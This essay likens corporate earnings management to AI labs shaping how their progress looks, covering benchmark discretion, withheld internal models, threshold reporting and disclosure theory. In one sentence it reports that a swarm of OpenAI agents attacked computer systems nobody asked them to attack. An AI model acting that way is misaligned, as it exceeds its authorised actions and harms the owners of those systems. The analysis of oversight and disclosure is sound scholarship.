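# Do AI labs manage how their progress looks? Smoothing, selective disclosure and reporting near thresholds

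## What is earnings management, and what would its counterpart be at an AI lab?

Earnings management is the use of discretion in accounting or business decisions to change how a company's reported profits look to outsiders. Much of it is legal. A company that sells on credit has to guess how many customers will never pay, and a company heading for a poor year can put off repairs until the next one. Choices like these move profit from one year into another, and managers whose pay depends on profit have a reason to care which year it falls in.

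AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They report to customers, investors, governments and the public on what their models can do, how fast the models are improving and how much risk they carry. The labs run many of the tests themselves, decide most of what to publish, and have models that almost nobody outside the company has used. A company's managers are in roughly the same position when they report profit. This raises the question of whether labs manage their reported progress the way some companies manage their earnings.

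### Why profit is partly an estimate

Profit is harder to measure than cash because accountants try to assign each sale and cost to the period it belongs to, regardless of when the money moves. The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting*, which sets out the ideas behind a widely used set of international accounting rules, calls this accrual accounting. An accrual is an entry that records a sale or cost before or after the cash moves. Accruals make profit a better guide to performance than a count of cash, but they require guesses. According to the framework, financial reports rest largely on "estimates, judgements and models rather than exact depictions".

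For example, *Earnings Management*, by Needles, Powers and Senyigit, describes a firm with net sales of $300,000 and income of $100,000 before it allows for bad debts, the money customers won't pay. Over the past five years, bad debts have ranged from $4,000 to $8,000 on the same sales, with no pattern. An estimate of $6,000 gives a profit of $94,000, but a manager could also defend an estimate of $4,000 or $8,000.

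Suppose the second year is slightly worse, with income of $96,000 before bad debts, and customers actually fail to pay $6,000 in each year. If the manager books $8,000 for bad debts in the first year, the extra $2,000 is not needed and comes back as income in the second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before bad debts | $100,000 | $96,000 | $196,000 |
| Bad debts, middle estimate | $6,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
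| **Profit, middle estimate** | **$94,000** | **$90,000** | **$184,000** |
| Bad debts, cautious estimate in year 1 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| **Profit, cautious estimate in year 1** | **$92,000** | **$92,000** | **$184,000** |

The total and every cash payment are the same either way. But an investor who reads only the profit line sees a steady firm instead of a declining one. Levitt (1998), in *The "Numbers Game"*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called such reserves "cookie jars" because companies fill them in good times and draw on them in bad ones.

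### Smoothing, disclosure and thresholds

A standard definition comes from a 1999 review by Paul Healy and James Wahlen, which Roychowdhury (2006) quotes in full in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*. Under this definition, managers engage in earnings management when they use their discretion in preparing the accounts or arranging the company's deals to change what the reports show, either to mislead some stakeholders about how the company is doing or to influence contracts that depend on the reported numbers. The definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely observe whether a manager intended to mislead. Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, define it more loosely as the strategic use of discretion to influence the reported figure, which doesn't require anyone to be deceived. The looser definition seems better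 suited to AI, where evidence about intentions is even scarcer.

*Smoothing* means reporting results that vary less from period to period than the underlying results do. The bad-debt reserve above is an example. *Income smoothing*, by Liu, Luong and colleagues, reviews 111 studies and describes two competing explanations for why managers do it. Managers may smooth to share what they know about the firm. If the firm above is really a $92,000-a-year business, two flat years show that better than a high one and a low one. Or they may smooth to hide how the firm is doing, in which case the bad news builds up and comes out later all at once. Researchers often struggle to tell which explanation applies, partly because a smooth series can also come from a business whose results are steady.

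*Discretionary disclosure* is choosing, within the law, whether to publish or withhold information. It fits Healy and Wahlen's definition less neatly because it leaves the profit figure unchanged and affects only the information published around it. It matters because managers can see the firm's internal numbers, while many investors, as the IFRS Foundation points out, cannot require a company to give them information directly and must rely on its general reports.

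*Threshold-beating* means arranging for a reported figure to fall just on the favourable side of a cutoff that triggers a reward or a penalty. Degeorge and colleagues studied three such cutoffs: zero profit, the profit of the same period a year earlier, and the forecast of stock-market analysts. Lenders set cutoffs too. If the firm in the table had promised its bank a profit of at least $91,000 every year, it would break that promise in year 2 using the middle estimate but keep it using the cautious one, so a single $2,000 entry can both smooth the series and beat a threshold. Managers who are close to their maximum bonus, or who fear that a good year will raise next year's target, have a reason to push profit down instead and save some for later.

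*Real management* changes what the company does, not only what it records. Roychowdhury looked for firms that avoided a loss by discounting to pull in sales, cutting spending on things like research and advertising, or making more goods than they could sell. Overproduction uses real money, but it raises reported profit by spreading fixed costs over more units. A factory with $100,000 of fixed costs that makes 1,000 units assigns $100 of fixed cost to each. If it makes 1,250, it assigns $80 to each. If it sells 1,000 units either way, the extra production lowers the reported cost of those sales by $20,000, which is counted in the value of the unsold stock instead.

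Executives in surveys that Roychowdhury cites were nonetheless more willing to do this than to adjust accruals. One likely reason is that auditors and regulators question estimates more readily than decisions about prices or production. Another is that a manager who waits until the books close may find the gap too big for accruals to cover, and by then it's too late to change operations.

In principle, earnings management excludes fraud. The Treadway Commission (1987), an American inquiry into false accounts, defined fraudulent reporting as "intentional or reckless conduct" that makes financial statements materially misleading, such as recording fictitious sales. In practice the boundary is unclear. Needles and colleagues compare the accounting rules here to a road sign that reads "Don't Drive Too Fast!" For example, an $8,000 estimate of bad debts is cautious, and $3,000 might be fair if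 the firm had begun checking its customers' credit. An estimate of $1,000 may be fraud if a manager picks it only to reach the target profit.

### How AI progress reaches the public

Outsiders get a mixture of documents and numbers about AI progress, only some of which they can check. Nobody publishes a single figure that measures this progress the way profit measures a company's performance.

The most visible is the launch post, which announces a new model. It usually contains a table of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The lab runs many of these tests and has considerable *measurement discretion*, the freedom to choose the test, settings and runs behind a reported score. It can decide how long the model may reason, which tools the model gets, and whether to count the first attempt or the best of several. After the release, anyone with access to the model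 can rerun the public benchmarks, though they may not be able to match the lab's settings. Outsiders can't rerun benchmarks that the lab keeps private.

A system card is the longer document a lab publishes with a model, describing its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 covers abilities such as software engineering and document creation, as well as safeguards, honesty and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as people intend). Labs do correct these documents. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic changed the model's score on one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, from 70.7% to 70.6%, a very small version of what accountants call a restatement. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests in a card, but they can't see the runs the lab left out.

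Risk reports are periodic published arguments about how dangerous a lab's models are. Anthropic's February 2026 report covers each threat separately, such as help with new biological weapons, and describes what the models can do, what protections exist and how much risk remains. The next report, in August, was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Much of the evidence in such reports is internal, so outsiders can't check it properly without the lab's cooperation.

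METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did one such check when it reviewed the part of the February report about AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the nonpublic material Anthropic shared, including an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for faster research. METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". This could easily be an honest mistake, but a reader with only the published summary would have had little chance of catching it.

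Pretraining loss is the most technical of these measures. Before a lab teaches a model to be useful, it trains the model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right one a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. The lab sees the loss throughout training, long before any launch. Two labs' losses are comparable only if both use the same text and split it into words and fragments in the same way, and an outsider can verify a loss only with access to the model's probabilities and the test text.

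Labs also make statements about internal models, which they have trained and may use themselves but have not released. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than its best Mythos model and which it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Customers cannot test such a model, so outsiders have little information beyond the lab's own account and whatever an invited evaluator may publish.

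### How a capability index combines benchmarks

A benchmark no longer separates good models once they all score close to 100%. A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Outsiders often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

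$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI) and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, $\alpha_b$, is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's example uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model that moves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

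Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best explain the whole collection of scores. This works because the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap. Two models tested on the same benchmark can be compared on it, and any other benchmark used to test either model can then be placed on the same scale. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, and reports a 90% interval for its ECI. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model's ECI can shift slightly when Epoch adds data about other models.

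If we invert the formula to estimate ECI from a single benchmark, a rise from 59% to 62% on WeirdML implies a gain of about 1.6 ECI points, and a rise from 72% to 75% on ARC-AGI implies about 0.7. The full estimate uses all of a model's benchmarks, so each one has less effect. But some scores in the index come from the labs' own documents, and Epoch AI acknowledges that labs may have cherry-picked those. It tries to offset this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favorable.

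*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it for forecasting and for detecting sudden accelerations in progress, as well as for ranking. The first two uses depend on the shape of the series over time.

Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes on the company's evaluations. The scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, and outsiders can't recompute them without the internal results. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above the company's Mythos 5, with wide error bars and without the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger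 Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) translated that gap into about a month of progress and guessed that it was an underestimate, because Anthropic had probably not bothered to give an internal tool a broad range of general skills. If he is right, an ordinary decision about what to train a model for also lowered the number that outsiders use to judge how far ahead the lab is.

### Pairing the practices

| Accounting practice | In a company | Possible counterpart at an AI lab |
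|---|---|---|
| Accounting estimate | Choosing a figure for bad debts from a defensible range | Measurement discretion: choosing the test, settings and runs behind a score |
| Smoothing | Building a reserve in a good year and releasing it in a bad one | Holding back a large gain and releasing it as several smaller ones |
| Discretionary disclosure | Keeping an internal sales forecast private | Leaving out a benchmark, a pretraining loss or the existence of an internal model |
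| Threshold-beating | Reporting a profit just above zero or just above the analysts' forecast | Reporting a score just above a rival's, or a risk finding just below the line that would require new safeguards |
| Real management | Cutting research spending, or overproducing, to reach a target | Changing the size, date or purpose of a training run to change what the lab will have to report |
| Fraud | Recording fictitious sales | Reporting results from tests that never took place |

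The right-hand column lists hypothetical practices, and each of them except fraud could have an innocent explanation. A lab may drop a benchmark because all its recent models get nearly full marks, or hold a model back because safety tests take time. Models may improve by similar amounts from one release to the next because the research itself advanced evenly.

The threshold row shows how hard this is to judge from outside. One threshold in Anthropic's August report is a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the time before AI sped up the work. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic judged it had not crossed this threshold, but was less confident of that than before. A lab might write that because it wanted to stay under a threshold, or because it was near one and being candid.

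### Where the analogy breaks

Earnings are counted in dollars, which can be added up, but AI capability has no agreed unit. Ten ECI points count as the same gain anywhere on the scale only because the method assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The choice of measure can also change how progress looks. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Steady progress on the ECI is therefore exponential growth in time horizon, and a lab can truthfully quote either.

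In the bad-debt example, the $2,000 had to come out of one year to go into the other because cash fixes the total across both years. Accounting researchers can look for that reversal. AI progress has no common unit, so nothing forces a similar reversal when a lab chooses a flattering benchmark, and the lab can make the same kind of choice again at the next launch. Holding back a model is closer to keeping a real reserve, but unlike a reserve of dollars, the model loses value as rivals catch up.

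Companies also report on a fixed schedule. Labs mostly report when they release something, so they choose when to report results as well as influencing the results themselves. This makes smoothing hard to define and harder to measure. Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a fixed schedule, but they are one company's practice.

A listed company must publish its profit under common rules, even in a bad year. The IFRS Foundation asks for information "without bias in the selection or presentation", and accountants have detailed standards for what that means. AI labs have no general duty to report how capable their best model is, and no shared standard for which benchmarks to run or how to run them.

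The last big difference is that financial auditors come every year and can ask to see the books. Their audits are far from perfect, since they work out a range of reasonable values for an estimate and, as Needles and colleagues note, rarely insist on an exact figure within it. Outside review of AI labs is new, and when METR checked the February report, it depended on what Anthropic agreed to share.

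## Why would a lab want its progress to look faster, slower or steadier?

Smoothing profits takes effort, can cost money and doesn't raise the total, so theorists have had to explain why managers do it. Their best-known explanations concern lenders, bosses and shareholders. All of them apply to AI labs to some extent, but they give labs different incentives for how to present their progress.

### Three theories of why managers do it

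Lenders can't see directly how risky a business is, so they judge it partly by how much its profits swing. In Trueman and Titman's model (*An Explanation for Accounting Income Smoothing*, 1988), wide swings suggest a greater chance that the firm will fail to pay its debts, so lenders charge more interest. A manager who can move profit from a good year into a bad one makes the firm look safer and so borrows more cheaply. Customers, workers and suppliers may also offer better terms to a firm that seems likely to survive. Even if lenders know that some firms smooth their profits, steady profits still count in a firm's favour as long as lenders can't tell which firms are able to smooth. A lab that raises money for data centres years before they earn anything has a similar reason to look steady.

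*A Theory of Income and Dividend Smoothing Based on Incumbency Rents* (Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, 1995) is about managers who enjoy their jobs and fear dismissal. In the theory, a board gives recent results more weight than old ones, so a good year soon counts for less. Suppose a board adds this year's profit to half of last year's and dismisses the manager if the sum is below $12 million. If profits are $12 million and then $5 million, the second-year sum is $11 million and the manager is dismissed. If the manager moves $3 million from the first year to the second, profits become $9 million and $8 million, the second-year sum is $12.5 million, and the manager keeps the job. A manager in trouble this year does the opposite and borrows from next year's profit, because that profit is no use to someone who has already been dismissed.

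An AI lab can copy only half of this, because it can save a gain for later by holding a model back but can't release a model it hasn't built. Suppose a lab's best internal model improves by 2, 14 and 2 points on a capability index over three quarters, and the lab releases gains of 2, 8 and 8. The public series looks steadier, but it is 6 points behind the internal one at the end of the second quarter. Progress looks slower than it is in the second quarter and faster than it is in the third. To show a gain before achieving it, the lab would have to use flattering test settings or announce a model early.

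*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) explains why managers inflate results even when nobody believes the inflated figures. In the model, a manager can raise this year's profit by $b$, for example by skipping a worthwhile investment that outsiders can't observe. Next year's profit falls by a larger amount, $c(b)$. The manager sells a fraction $\pi$ of their shares at today's price and keeps the rest. Investors forecast future profits from past ones and give the current year a weight of $\alpha_0$.

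An extra dollar of profit this year raises the forecast for every future year by $\alpha_0$ dollars. At a discount rate of $r$, this adds $\alpha_0/r$ to the value of the shares, and the manager collects the fraction $\pi$ of that. The manager also bears only part of next year's loss, having sold some of the shares. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\alpha_0}{r}\right)$$

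where $c'(b)$ is the amount of next year's profit the manager will give up for one more dollar now. With a discount rate of 10%, a manager who sells no shares stops at $1.10, which is also best for the firm. A manager who sells 10% of their shares, when investors give the current year half the weight, goes up to about $1.83.

Investors in the model know that managers inflate profits, so they subtract the inflation they expect. They would subtract the same amount from an honest figure, so managers keep inflating. Something similar could happen with benchmarks. If readers assume that every launch post shows the best of several settings, a lab that reports an average run looks worse than it is. Flattering scores could then be normal even if they deceive hardly anyone. In Stein's equilibrium, the inflation is also the same every year, so it doesn't affect year-to-year changes in profit. It is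 therefore less of a problem than smoothing for a forecaster who cares about the trend.

Stein expects weaker pressure on start-ups, because their current profits are a poor guide to their future ones. With a weight of 0.1 on the current year, the manager in the example stops at about $1.34. AI labs resemble start-ups in this respect, but investors may treat the latest model's capability as a better guide to future profits, which would shift the pressure to capability reports.

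### What finance chiefs told researchers

The best direct evidence on managers' motives is a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. They emailed it to 3,174 financial executives, handed out paper copies at a New York conference in November 2003, and received answers from 401 firms. Most of their results concern the 312 firms they could identify as publicly traded. They also interviewed 20 executives at length.

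Assuming the same cash flows either way, 96.9% of the respondents preferred smooth earnings to bumpy ones. To get smooth earnings, 78% said their firm would give up some value (52% a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount). Among technology firms, about 92% would do so, mostly for a small sacrifice, though that group contained only around 40 firms. One interviewee described an unexpected $400 million gain from selling a company. To look steady, the firm paid for financial contracts that turned the gain into $40 million of income in each of the next ten quarters.

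The executives' reasons fit Trueman and Titman's explanation well. Of those surveyed, 88.7% agreed that investors see smooth earnings as less risky, and 66.2% agreed that smooth earnings assure customers and suppliers that the business is stable. Only 24.3% agreed that smoothing clarifies the firm's true performance, which is a problem for the theory that managers smooth earnings to share what they know. Several interviewees also preferred to beat a target narrowly, because beating it by a lot leads analysts to "ratchet up" their expectations.

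These answers are beliefs and stated intentions from the roughly one in ten executives who responded. They are also more than twenty years old and come from companies whose main public number is profit. I expect labs to share the preference for predictability, but we can't use these percentages to estimate how many labs would act on it.

### Investors and the stock market

Investors have the clearest reason of any audience to reward a lab whose progress looks fast, and Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The company sold them to the public the day before at $83 each, above the expected range and at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised $81 billion, the largest such offering on record, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety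 concerns* (2026). OpenAI is still private but may list in 2027, so it also has public investors to prepare for. One finance chief told Graham and colleagues that private firms manage their earnings before they go public.

Once a lab is listed and its staff and early backers can sell their shares, today's price matters more to them, which in Stein's model means more inflation. But a listed company also has to file regular financial reports, and investors can sue if its filings mislead them about something important. This makes an outright false claim about a model riskier, but does less to stop a lab from choosing a favourable benchmark.

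Investors don't reward only speed, though. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the opening, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, their highest close since the listing, according to a Korean market report, 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

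Other events could also have contributed to the 16% rise, so it doesn't show how much investors valued slowing down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) shows that the shares had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement. They had fallen below the $83 offer price earlier that week, so some buyers may have thought them cheap. Other AI stocks also rose on the Monday, including Alphabet, which gained 7.4%. Nolan notes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so investors were also reacting to a story that made the company look very fast.

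Even without the rumours, investors might see a delay as good news because they infer that Anthropic has a large enough lead to wait six weeks, that its next model is powerful enough to need extra care, or that an expensive accident has become less likely. One day's share price can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is some evidence against the view that a listed lab must always want to look as fast as possible.

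### Customers, recruits and rivals

Customers want the best model they can afford, so high scores help a lab sell. But a business that builds a product on a model also wants to know that next year's version will work with it and that the supplier will still be in business. In the survey, 82.9% of technology firms agreed that smooth earnings reassure customers and suppliers. Appearing to improve quickly can also delay sales, because a customer who hears that a much better model is two months away may put off signing a contract for the current one.

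How fast a lab seems to be progressing can affect whom it hires and keeps. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes of Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and of eight- or nine-figure pay for top engineers at its competitors. People who can choose among such offers will often prefer the lab that seems to be winning, especially if part of their pay is in shares. Others care more about caution, and the appearance of very fast progress can give them a reason to leave. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them because they think it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

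It is harder to say how a lab would want its progress to look to rivals. A lab that looks far ahead may discourage a weaker competitor from entering the race, or frighten a strong one into spending more. Looking behind may make rivals complacent, but it may also worry everyone else. Publishing a result can also hurt a lab's competitive position by showing rivals what is possible. A lab that wants its competitors to slow down with it has another reason to influence what they believe, since few companies will agree to a pause that they think locks in someone else's lead.

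### Regulators and the public

A lab has a reason to avoid surprising regulators, because they can restrict it. *A Theory of Income Smoothing When Insiders Know More Than Outsiders* (Acharya and Lambrecht, 2015) models a similar situation in companies. In their model, insiders report the income that outsiders expect, because a surprise might lead outsiders to intervene. Insiders also produce less than they could, to avoid raising expectations for later years. A lab could similarly slow its actual progress by running a smaller training project. A lab near a regulatory threshold has a further reason to look slow.

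But governments also fund AI, buy it and worry about falling behind other countries. A lab that looks fast can argue that its success is in the national interest. Amodei argues against stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might build it first, and that argument is more persuasive if the technology is advancing quickly. A lab that wants new safety rules also has to convince lawmakers that they are urgently needed, and it may fail. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of several rival companies agreed within hours after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, but Washington called it a hoax.

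An impressive new model can please users but alarm voters. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on AI that improves itself. A lab worried about that reaction might prefer a series of modest releases to a single dramatic one.

### OpenAI's case for small steps

OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition to AI that is generally smarter than people gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations. It also argued that releasing weaker systems first, which it calls iterative deployment, exposes mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

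OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI and surprise don't go together, and that because people still perceived leaps between models, perhaps OpenAI should release them even more iteratively. Altman was openly treating steadier-looking progress as a goal, and his reason, avoiding surprise, did not involve misleading anyone.

The argument for gradual release is strong when each release follows soon after the work behind it, because a steady series of releases then shows the lab's progress accurately. It is weaker when a lab makes a large jump internally and divides it up afterwards. In the earlier example of gains of 2, 14 and 2 points, dividing up the jump gives the public more time to adapt to using the better models. But it gives lawmakers less time to prepare for what already exists, unless the lab tells them about the internal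 model. A lab could release its models gradually and still disclose the jump when it happens, so the argument doesn't justify gradual disclosure. The argument also assumes that frequent releases don't make rivals race harder, which they might.

### Are safety warnings marketing?

When a lab warns that its model is dangerous, it is also claiming that the model is powerful. If the lab withholds the model, outsiders can't easily check the claim, and the lab gets a reputation for both strength and responsibility. Critics have long suspected that labs issue these warnings to gain that reputation.

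Karpf makes a version of this charge. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion while calling for a slowdown. Karpf also argues that the proposed rules all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He thinks Anthropic is winning the race, so a slower one would suit it.

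In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) replies that Anthropic has spent years studying and publicising these risks "even when this gets us accused of hype". He points to evidence from outside the company, chiefly an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He also commits Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access before any law requires it, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises.

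The best way to judge between them is probably to look at what Anthropic has given up to act on its warnings. It has delayed a model and begun moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as security and alignment, according to Nolan. That is a lot to give up if the warnings are only advertising. Still, outsiders can't see the original training schedule, so they can't confirm how long the delay was. Anthropic will also wait only 14 days before using a new model to improve the next, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the difference as a sign of investor pressure.

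A sincere warning can also work as marketing, and it can make progress look faster even while its author is trying to slow progress down. In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and promises that progress "will still seem fast" after a slowdown.

### Where the motives conflict

The sharpest conflict is between investors, who usually want evidence of a lead, and regulators, who may act on the same evidence. A lab might try to give investors an exciting launch post and regulators a reassuring risk report, but both documents are public. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, 1989) shows that addressing two audiences at once can make a speaker more honest, because a lie that helps with one hurts with the other. This effect depends on how much the speaker cares about each audience, and it fails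 if the audiences don't read the same things.

Recruits and customers also have conflicting preferences, since each group includes people who want speed and people who want caution. Steady progress can be fast or slow, so a lab could try to please investors with a high rate of progress and regulators by showing no sudden jumps. This stops working when the lab has a jump it would need to hide or a bad quarter it would need to fill.

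The incentive also depends on how good the news is. Kirschenheiter's *Can 'Big Bath' and Earnings Smoothing Coexist as Equilibrium Financial Reporting Strategies?* finds that managers smooth good news but make bad enough news look even worse, so that they can report more profit later. The same manager, with the same investors, can therefore push the reported figure up in one period and down in the next.

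To predict whether a lab will, on balance, want its progress to look faster, slower or steadier, we would need to know how much it cares about each audience and what it is holding back. Neither is public, and both can change quickly. A lab about to sell shares may want to look fast, then want to look slow a month later if Congress is drafting a bill. There are good theoretical reasons to expect labs to manage appearances to some degree, but to know in which direction, we need evidence about what particular labs reported and what they knew at the time.

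## When does theory predict that a lab will keep a result to itself?

A lab can change how its progress looks without misstating anything, by leaving some results unpublished. Since about 1980, economists have studied when companies do this, starting with an argument that it shouldn't work.

### Why withholding shouldn't work

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument that economists call unravelling in 1981. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains it with students who can choose whether to show employers their grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students above 3.8 show theirs. Employers will guess that everyone else has about 2.9, the middle of the remaining range. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then look better by showing their grades. Once they do, employers' guess about the rest falls to 2.45, and students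 just above that also gain by showing theirs. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain.

If the argument held for AI labs, we could read every benchmark missing from a system card as a terrible score. That can't be right, since no lab publishes every benchmark it could run. The argument needs several assumptions, and each of them can fail at an AI lab:

- Publishing costs nothing. In practice, staff have to check a result before it goes out, and rivals may learn from it.
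- Outsiders know that the lab has the result. Often they don't know whether it ran the test.
- Whatever the lab publishes is true. Outsiders usually can't check this for an internal model.
- The lab wants every reader to be as impressed as possible. A lab may in fact want to impress investors and not rivals.
- Readers notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion. Someone skimming a launch post may not know which benchmarks to look for.

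Economists have mostly relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and which results stay hidden depends on which assumption fails.

### When publishing costs something

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Suppose a result is worth somewhere between 0 and 1 to the lab's reputation, with every value equally likely, and publishing costs $c$ whatever the result. A lab that publishes a result of $x$ ends up with $x - c$. If outsiders expect labs to withhold everything below a cutoff $x$, they value a silent lab at the average hidden result, $x/2$. A lab exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so

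$$x - c = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = 2c$$

*Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) gives the same cutoff. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, labs withhold any result below 0.2, and outsiders value a silent lab at 0.1. With a cost of 0.5 or more, no lab publishes, because publishing even a perfect result would leave it no better off than staying silent.

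In this model, labs withhold weak benchmark scores, but a withheld score may be only slightly too weak to justify the cost of publishing it. Readers undervalue some silent labs and overvalue others, but are right on average. Smith points out that publishing therefore can't raise a firm's valuation on average, so the firm would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing anything. A lab that refuses on principle to discuss unreleased models has made something like that commitment. If it always keeps to the policy, outsiders can't infer anything from its silence about a particular model.

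Part of the cost may be a proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers when a disclosure helps its rivals. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines information as proprietary if disclosing it reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. Publishing a score on a familiar benchmark would probably do a lab little financial harm, but describing the training method behind it could save a rival months of work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that labs can publish what their competitors already know with little or no loss of competitive advantage. Proprietary cost is therefore a good reason to withhold information only when rivals don't already have it.

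The model's weak point is that it assumes the same cost for every result. Rivals probably learn more from a breakthrough than from a small improvement. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) lets the cost of disclosure grow with the amount the manager knows and outsiders don't. In a simple version where publishing costs 30% of a result's value, a lab at any cutoff $x$ keeps $0.7x$ by publishing and gets only $0.5x$ by staying silent, so it publishes, and the model again unravels to full disclosure. The prediction that labs hide weak results therefore relies more on fixed costs, such as staff time, than on the fear of helping rivals.

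### When outsiders don't know whether there is a result

In 1985, Ronald Dye relaxed a different assumption, that outsiders know whether a firm has anything to publish. Jung and Kwon developed the idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). In their model, publishing is free, but a firm with nothing to publish can't prove that it has nothing.

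Let $p$ be the probability that a lab has a result, and let results again lie evenly between 0 and 1. A silent lab either has no result, in which case outsiders expect the average of 1/2, or has one below the cutoff $x$, in which case they expect $x/2$. They weight the two cases by how likely each is. At the cutoff, publishing and silence must again be worth the same:

$$x = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + px\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{(1-p) + px}$$

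Multiplying out gives $px^2 + 2(1-p)x - (1-p) = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$x = \frac{\sqrt{1-p} - (1-p)}{p}$$

The cutoff is about 0.41 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.24 when $p$ is 0.9, so a lab with a result hides it less often when outsiders are fairly sure it has one. But the chance that a silent lab is hiding a result rises from 29% to 68%, because fewer labs are silent for lack of a result.

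For example, suppose a lab has reported the same coding benchmark for its last five models and leaves it out for the sixth. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the lab ran the test, so the omission is a bad sign. If the lab has never mentioned an obscure benchmark, leaving it out means very little. Smith suggests using Verrecchia's model where managers clearly have the information, such as when they redact a contract, and Dye's where outsiders can't tell whether they have it, such as when a drug company is waiting for trial results. Either model can apply to a lab, depending on whether outsiders can tell that it ran the test in question.

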